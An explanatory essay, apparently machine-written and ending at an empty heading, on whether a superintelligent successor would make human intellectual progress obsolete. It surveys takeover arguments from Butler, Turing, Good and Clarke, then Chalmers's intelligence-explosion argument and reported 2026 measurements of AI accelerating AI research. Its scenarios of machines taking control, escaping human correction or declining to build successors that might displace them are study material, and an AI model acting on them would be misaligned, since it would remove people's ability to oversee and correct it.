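# Would a Superintelligent Successor Make Human Intellectual Progress Obsolete? The Arguments For and Against Machines Taking Over

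## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far better than the human one at nearly everything people use their minds for. Since the nineteenth century various writers, several of them mathematicians, have argued that machines will overtake human thought, that human discovery will then lose its point, and that machines will come to direct the world. Others accept some of these claims and reject the rest, and a few welcome the whole prospect. One claim can be true while another is false, so it helps to know who argued for each and on what grounds.

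### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived and began writing about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

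Butler treated machines as a new kingdom alongside plants and animals, and traced it back to the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He described the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought it might one day make clocks extinct. He asked what creature would follow humanity in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

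Butler reached this answer without assuming that machines would think. He expected people to keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect has done for humans, and to spend more and more of their own lives tending them. In the end, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this life might be comfortable, because owners mostly treat their animals kindly and because machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. But he added that people could count on this comfort only until machines could reproduce without human help, and that people have every interest in bringing that about.

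Butler closed by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers thought this impossible, he added, their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the citizens go to war and destroy every machine from the previous 300 years, as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* recounts. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this (the letter has a joke about the courtship of steam engines), but his idea that people could lose control to machines by depending on them, without a revolt or anyone deciding on it, deserves to be taken seriously.

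### Turing and Good

In his May 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the basic theory of the computer, argued that a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any other calculating machine. He called this property universality. If the brain is a calculating machine, he reasoned, a computer can imitate it too. Turing granted that critics could reasonably challenge his assumptions, and that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

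Turing's most quoted remark on the subject comes from another talk of the same year. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for how this might happen. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists the remark as a case of rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing explained why machines would surpass human intelligence but not why they would then take control, and much of the later dispute is about what reasons would support that second step.

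I. J. Good, a statistician, worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that all the problems of science and technology would then be handed over to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

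Six years later, he gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

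Most people who quote the sentence leave out the proviso, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and the omission changes the meaning a good deal. Good hoped the machine would tell people how to control it; he did not assume they would already know. But a machine that gives honest and complete advice about its own restraint is already doing what its makers want, so the proviso assumes most of the control it was meant to secure.

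Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought Good had not followed his idea to its more disturbing consequences. Vinge objected that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good still wanted the machine built. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early, a claim Barrat connects with the arms race and the other dangers of the time. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and wrote that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

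### Clarke's two versions

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer who worked with Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, brought these ideas to a wide audience. His "The Obsolescence of Man" appeared in Playboy in 1961 and became a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* in 1962. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, transcribes much of the chapter from the book's 1999 edition.

Clarke began with the prehistoric apes that picked up sticks and sharp stones. Once they used tools, they benefited from walking upright and having dexterous hands, and they no longer needed large canine teeth. Over time this produced *Homo sapiens*, and the ape-men who first used tools died out. Clarke wrote that it is therefore more accurate to say that "tools invented man" than the reverse. He thought the cycle was starting again, except that this time "the tool we have invented is our successor."

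This argument from history is weaker than it sounds. Prehistoric tools changed the conditions in which natural selection acted, but the tool users' successors were their own descendants. The parallel therefore cannot show that a tool will replace its maker. Clarke needed a separate argument that machines would become cleverer than people, and he offered one from engineering. Nerve cells are slow, bulky and wasteful compared with electronic parts, and the mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient. A living body must also rebuild itself constantly while it works, and it can survive almost nowhere in the universe without protection. These points concern hardware and leave open whether anyone would find the right program, the difficulty Turing had admitted to. In a postscript, Clarke conceded that a computer like HAL in *2001*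 had proved far harder to build than enthusiasts had imagined.

Clarke was untroubled by the outcome. He thought there might be a short golden age of partnership, perhaps a merging of people with machines, after which the organic part might become a hindrance and have to be discarded. Most people, he thought, would dislike the idea of humanity as a "pampered specimen in some biological museum", but he found that attitude hard to share, since no individual lives for ever and he saw no reason why a species should. Four decades later he was more guarded. In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, an introduction to a book of photographs from space probes, Clarke (2003) wrote that our tools "may well turn out to be our successors", and that they might bring either extinction or irrelevance.

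Playboy also published Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine*, in December 1968, which brought together nearly all the parts of the question. Clarke started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Machines would improve themselves, with each computer generation lasting perhaps a few months, until ultraintelligent machines replaced the merely intelligent ones. He quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the proviso.

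Clarke also expected that, well before the late twenty-first century, the talents of average and even superior people would be as "unsalable in the market place" as their muscle power. The exceptions would be jobs such as gardening, fishing and odd repairs, which take dexterity and adaptability more than high intelligence. Society would have to organise itself around "full unemployment", and boredom would replace war and hunger as the chief enemy. His remedy was education, together with games. He thought people would keep playing chess even when all the grandmasters were electronic, and that they would set up their own categories and play better chess among themselves.

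In Clarke's picture, the main purpose of science would become "to understand and to enjoy" rather than to discover. The machines' knowledge would be open to everyone, though much of it might be beyond human comprehension. Clarke saw nothing humiliating in this, since a few steps into the New York Public Library can already make a person feel small. His picture depends on how much of the machines' knowledge people could follow, which he did not specify. If they could follow most of it, they would live like keen students with an excellent library, but if they could follow almost none, they might have enjoyment with little understanding.

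Finally, Clarke described how the two societies would live alongside each other. The machines would have their own culture, in the deep sea or in orbit, and would have constant but light contact with human life. Clarke compared the humans to the Amish of Pennsylvania, a farming community that prospers inside a larger society while rejecting much of its technology. He thought the arrangement could last for many centuries. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he asked how many people a world run by machines would need, guessed at a million or fewer, and joked that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ under 150. The joke shows that the machines would hold the power. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison, because the Amish keep their way of life partly through the tolerance and laws of the country around them.

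### The main terms

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the words "virtually all". A chess program that far outplays any person is therefore not a superintelligence, while a human with enough technological enhancement could be one. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since the machine must far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Neither definition includes consciousness, wishes or power, so anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would want to rule, or would be kind, has to argue for that separately.

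A *tool* serves goals that its user sets, and the user can judge the result and stop using the tool. Ada Lovelace had a similar idea in mind when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a Victorian design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does what it is programmed to do, but he pointed out that people can give an order without knowing what will result. A machine may therefore follow its program exactly and still produce something that its user did not foresee and may not be able to judge.

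A *successor* is a being that takes over humans' current role as the leading thinkers and deciders. It need not be hostile or biologically descended from humans. Clarke used both words for the same machine, which is partly why his slogan is striking and hard to assess.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings is an early statement of this goal. Alignment differs from control, because a machine's aims, good or bad, don't determine whether people can switch it off.

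*Takeover* here means that effective control over the future passes from humans to machines, whether the machines seize it or people hand it over. Butler described a handover, and so did Good when he compared people to lemmings. Policy documents use a related phrase, "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ on which outcomes it includes and how soon to expect them.

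### Surpassing, losing control, dying out

Machines could surpass people without people losing control, and people could lose control without dying out. Popular discussion often conflates these three outcomes.

In his radio talk, Turing imagined machines that think better than humans do while humans keep them "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but people still decided when the machine ran and what it was for. This shows that a machine can outperform people at a task while remaining under their control, though a single game is a poor guide to a machine that is better at nearly everything, including finding ways round an off switch.

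Butler's domestic animals are the plainest example of lost control without extinction. Horses and dogs are numerous, but they do not decide how many of them there will be or where they will live. Clarke's dual culture is a gentler version, in which people are no longer the dominant species but live on as a small and probably nomadic population while the machines go their own way. Survival of this sort need not be good. Vinge counted physical extinction as only one possible result of superhuman machines and doubted that it was the most frightening. He also imagined near-human minds surviving as components of larger systems, so single-mindedly devoted to their task that they would seem mad today.

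Humans could also lose control or die out before any machine becomes superintelligent. Clarke, drawing on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, noted that machines less intelligent than people might escape control by acting so fast that human criticism would come too late. The human race could also die out without any involvement from intelligent machines, for example in a nuclear war. Good had this kind of danger in mind in 1965, when he thought an ultraintelligent machine might save humanity.

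These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. If a machine proves a hard theorem, that supports the claim that machines are surpassing people at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about who will be in charge and weaker evidence about whether people will survive. Arguments about control have to address motives, institutions and the ability to intervene. An argument for extinction also has to explain why machines in control would destroy people or let them disappear.

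By the end of 2026, the first of these outcomes was no longer speculation, at least in some fields. AI systems worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code and did a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remained imperfect, and the companies building them still described superintelligence as yet to come.

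## The argument that machine intelligence would outrun human intellect

Machines can be ahead of people in mathematics or programming without being far ahead at everything. Writers who expect the lead to keep widening mostly rely on Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out this idea as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument failed.

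### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, was a system as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
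4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", which means roughly "unless something stops the designers from using their abilities". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. This timeline is more cautious than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Chalmers offered two arguments that AI will exist. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs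 would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2026, systems that had proved famous theorems still fell short of people at some tasks that need judgement, so whether AI in his sense already exists depends on how one averages over abilities.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Similarly, a more exact simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. Machine learning is extendible because its users can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies built today's systems with machine learning and have been extending the method for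 years, which makes this the safest of the three premises.

The step to superintelligence is harder to defend. Here Chalmers relied on Good's reasoning, and he saw that it needs a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold forever, since a hundred or so steps might be enough, but it could fail early. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, short of superintelligence.

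Chalmers thought the returns were more likely to grow than shrink. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because Turing also had a long mathematical tradition and the help of engineers, and would not have designed a computer without them.

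He also admitted that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. A claim that each generation is "10 per cent more intelligent" therefore means little until someone says what the scale measures.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He did not define it as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would reduce the argument to the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

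Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motivation. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, governments might forbid it, or the machines themselves might decline to build successors that could displace them. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle, though he doubted that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, most thought the American government would not try to prevent such machines because it would fear that a foreign power would build them first.

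By 2026 people were openly discussing a defeater of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called on AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. If they did so and kept to it, that would not refute Chalmers's argument, because he claims only what would happen without such an obstacle. Anyone who wanted a date or a probability from the argument would therefore also need to estimate what people will choose to do.

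Chalmers noted that resource limits are hard to classify. A shortage of computing power might be an outside circumstance that holds back a capable designer, or it might mean that the designer never had the capacity. How the shortage is classified affects whether it weakens the argument itself or only the argument's timetable.

### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine could outrun people by thinking faster, by existing in many copies, or by having thoughts that people cannot have. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Chalmers does not count a faster version of the same mind as more intelligent.

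In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, following a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, gave a version of the argument based on speed alone. Suppose computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and all the doublings together take four years. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but computers could still become very fast before they reached physical limits.

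Solomonoff also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse relied heavily on a similar idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They estimated that AI's total thinking was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They argued that once AI could do research about as well as people, this growth could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Their argument does not require a machine with thoughts beyond human reach, because an enormous number of competent artificial researchers would be enough.

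Whether people could understand a machine's results depends partly on whether it is only faster than they are or better in kind. If it thinks like a good mathematician at a thousand times the speed, people can still follow its results at their own pace, though they will fall further behind. A machine that is better in kind might produce results that nobody could follow in any amount of time. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Even if machines become faster or more numerous than people, it does not follow that their thinking will be as far beyond people as human thinking is beyond dogs.

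### A simple model of growth

A short equation shows what the dispute over returns is about:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, t is time in years, c sets the basic pace, and k determines how strongly intelligence affects the rate of improvement. If k is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which is the simplest form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If k is less than 1, doubling intelligence less than doubles the rate of improvement, and if k is more than 1, it more than doubles the rate.

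Let I be 1 at the start and c be 0.5 a year. When k is 1, the solution is I = e^(0.5t), which is ordinary exponential growth. When k is 0.5, it is I = (1 + 0.25t)^2, and when k is 1.5, it is I = 1/(1 − 0.25t)^2.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

The three cases start at the same level and initially grow at the same rate. After one year they differ too little for an imperfect test to tell them apart, but after four years one of them has reached infinity. No real quantity does that, so by then the equation has stopped describing anything and some limit it leaves out has taken effect. A k above 1 does not always bring quick results. With k at 1.1 and the same c, reaching infinity takes twenty years.

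Machines can keep improving without limit even with diminishing returns. With k at 0.5, growth never stops, though its percentage rate falls as the machines improve. In Chalmers's halving series, however, the gains shrink so fast that their total never passes a fixed ceiling.

The disagreement is largely about k and how c changes. Better researchers raise k, but it falls if easy discoveries run out, new data are scarce, or each idea needs a costly experiment that thinking can't replace. Spending more on computers can raise c for a while even if the machines contribute nothing to research. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured k and a single number for intelligence leaves out most of what people want to know. It still suggests that if k is above 1, percentage growth should keep rising as the machines improve. A single jump to a faster pace could just as well come from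 a larger c.

### Kelly's five objections

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that people who expect a superintelligence make five assumptions without evidence.

He argued first that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody calls squirrels geniuses. Chalmers had already answered this objection by restating his argument without any general notion of intelligence. If an ability such as programming helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, it can grow in a loop, and any other ability that rises with it will grow too. Which abilities rise together remains an open question. Chalmers thought scientific ability was a more likely candidate than happiness, and he suspected that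 calculation would follow more readily than wisdom.

Kelly also argued that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not have them either, because improving a design in one respect means giving something up in another. He expected many specialised machines. This is the most clearly outdated part of his case. By late 2026 the same models were writing software and proving theorems, although, like people, they were still much better at some things than at others.

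His doubts about cost concerned machines that think as humans do. He suspected that only something like wet brain tissue could run a humanlike mind at a practical speed and price. He may be right, and the AI systems of 2026 do not refute this, since their makers did not copy brains. But Chalmers's argument requires only that machines have superior abilities, however they get them, so the objection applies to only one way of building such machines.

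Kelly's fourth objection was that nothing else in nature is infinite, and that nobody had shown the limit of intelligence to be far above the human level. He is surely right that there is a limit, but it could still be very distant, and Chalmers thought it would be odd if evolution had happened to stop close to it. In mathematics, at least, machines have since solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, so the best human performance was not the limit there.

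Kelly's last objection has held up best. He used "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more thinking. To learn how a disease develops or how particles collide, someone has to run experiments, and faster thinking does not speed up cells or accelerators. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and waste fewer, which might save years, but it could not deduce the results by thought alone. The objection has less force in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. AI research falls in between because its experiments run on computers but are large, expensive and often slow.

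### Firms that already improve their own tools

The technologist Ramez Naam made a related point in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Intel uses computers to design the chips for the next computers. With tens of thousands of engineers and the best computers available, the company is already, in a sense, a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, yet it hasn't produced an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Magnus Vinding similarly argued in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that the ability to make better machines is spread across the whole economy. A new chip depends on mines, optics, power stations and thousands of suppliers, so improving one program speeds up only a small part of the process.

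Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that Intel's feedback loop depended on people. Its chips got faster every couple of years, but its engineers kept thinking at the same speed, and the firm could add more of them only by hiring. An AI that did the engineers' work would remove that limit. This is a good reply, but it doesn't answer Vinding's point about suppliers. Even if AI replaced every chip designer, someone would still have to build the factory. Replacing engineers would speed up software more, since a company can install a better algorithm on the computers it already has.

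The argument therefore depends a good deal on how much of the research AI systems can take over and how much that speeds it up. Until recently there was almost no evidence on either question.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The company added that AI could not yet develop its own successor without human help, and that this ability was not inevitable.

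Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa gave two possible explanations for the eightfold figure. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending most of the time they saved on work that AI had not sped up. Or coding may have become only moderately faster, but extra code was so useful that people wrote much more of it. These conclusions were Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagreed with them.

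Surveys do not settle the matter either, because people are poor judges of how AI tools change their work. When METR (2026) asked people about this, the median answer was that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had complained that the company's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much.

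In September Anthropic tried to measure directly how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February, though Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had taken it over. The rise is large enough that even considerable error would not erase it, but the result would be more convincing if people also graded a sample.

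These figures don't show whether the models themselves were improving any faster. METR studied that question between August and October 2026, when a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

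Overall, the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

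Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they rested on redacted evidence. It concluded that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part of the report for estimating k.

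### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated how much research labour it would take to double progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. Her calculation also roughly quantifies Kelly's point that thinking is only one input to progress.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, any acceleration must come from better methods. If these used to account for half of all progress, they must arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments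 stays the same, output rises only with the square root of the labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final guess was that AI was multiplying the researchers' labour by about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve, which appears to agree closely, but this is the kind of self-report METR had warned about. A factor of ten would be more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra stressed that this differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because teams waste effort on coordination.

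On these numbers, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress. This supports Kelly and Naam against anyone who expects a clever enough program to transform itself overnight, but it does not show that growth will level off. If better models multiply the labour again next year, progress can keep accelerating even at this ratio. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation of this kind would lead to superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the compounding continues, which is the point in dispute.

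### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the July models had been low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

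On 10 November, in a filing for its public share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares this with a document from the previous day, which says that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because an expectation is enough under the policy. But the November announcement is therefore partly a forecast by a company with an interest in how fast investors think it is progressing.

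### Evidence for a slower pace

METR's own analysis contains lower figures. Other reasonable ways of handling the test scores gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from every developer. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the Anthropic figure is the better guide. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone are consistent with slower progress, with one jump when Anthropic released the first Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

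Earlier in the year, it was also reasonable to expect progress to slow to its former pace. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted that this length had begun to double about every three and a half months instead of every seven, and included a scenario in which it returned to the old rate by the end of 2026. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially.

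The same update gives the best current support for Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which developers find hard to train because a program can't check the answers as it can check a proof or code. Choosing a research direction also requires judgement, and the right answer may take years to appear. If models stay weak at this while getting faster at the rest of the work, AI research will increasingly have to wait for people to decide what is worth trying.

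## What it would mean for human intellectual progress to become obsolete

Human thought contributes to AI research as long as that research depends on people to decide what is worth trying. If machines became better than people at both choosing and solving problems, many would call human intellectual progress obsolete, but they could mean three different things.

People who say human intellectual progress would become obsolete might mean that human work would be *unneeded*, because the results would come just as soon and be just as good without it. They might mean that human contributions would be *impossible*, because nobody could follow the newest work or add to it. Or they might mean that human inquiry would be *pointless*, so that even people able to do it would have no good reason to.

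People can still do work that is no longer needed. Cheap calculators made long division by hand unnecessary, but anyone can still learn it. Inquiry can also be worthwhile for people who cannot contribute new knowledge. Most students of general relativity will never contribute to the theory, and few of them think they are wasting their time. Understanding a result also takes different abilities from discovering it, since a reader can follow a proof that she could never have found. People might therefore lose the ability to contribute to a science long before they lose the ability to understand it.

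In practice, though, people who believed inquiry was pointless could lose the ability to do it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes this danger in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, his response to a June 2026 statement by mathematicians about AI. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. Gowers fears that AI could have a similar effect if people no longer felt it was worth spending years becoming experts.

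Something like this once happened on a small scale without machines. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston recalled that as a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. He thought plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. In his view, people left because his papers were too hard to learn from, and because they wanted understanding and credit of their own more than they wanted answers. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how people can leave a field while there is still work they could do in it.

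### The argument for pointlessness

A simple argument leads from better machines to the conclusion that human inquiry is pointless:

1. Machines will do every intellectual task better than people.
2. Intellectual progress is valuable only for its products, such as theorems, cures and inventions.
3. Nobody has a reason to make something that others can make better.
4. So people will have no reason to pursue intellectual progress themselves.

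The argument is that human contributions will be pointless because they will be unneeded, not because they will be impossible. This inference needs the word "only" in the second line, because any other source of value would give people a reason to carry on. "Better" also has to include "more cheaply", or people might still be worth employing because they cost less.

Similar reasoning is sound in many other cases. Once printing was cheap, copying books by hand was a poor way to supply readers, however skilled the scribes were. The question is whether science and mathematics are like supplying books.

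### What has to happen after a proof

In July 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a public lecture on this subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. This is a much weaker assumption than that machines will do everything better. He then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems.

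Mathematical progress involves proof generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization. Rewarding only the number of solutions would reward wrong ones, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so someone also has to explain it clearly. Even a clear proof does little for the subject until other mathematicians have digested it, accepted it and begun to use it in their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization and considers the most valuable, mathematicians restate the result in its most natural form, find its "right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results and put it in the textbooks.

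For most of history, mathematicians could leave the later stages unstated. Solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which attracted students, who eventually wrote the textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. AI can produce a solution without the rest. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people target it.

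Tao expects mathematics to move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, with proofs appearing faster than people can check, write up, referee or work into the general theory. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao wants them to give less credit for being first and more for helping others understand. He also suggests publishing a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer had verified it.

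Tao gives several reasons to think people will remain essential to the later stages. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new idea. They can also be too smooth. When a human author finds a step difficult, it usually shows, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader learns where to slow down. Tao says he came to understand the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling in frustration through his papers. Acceptance and canonicalization depend on a community slowly reaching agreement, which authors and their software cannot do on its behalf.

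The complaints about style concern AI's current skill at exposition, which Tao himself expects to improve considerably. His point about agreement is more durable because it doesn't depend on skill. A machine cannot accept a result on a community's behalf, just as it cannot cast citizens' votes in an election, however good its political judgement. But the results may not need human acceptance, since AI systems could go on building on verified theorems that no person had read.

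### Machines that explain and organise

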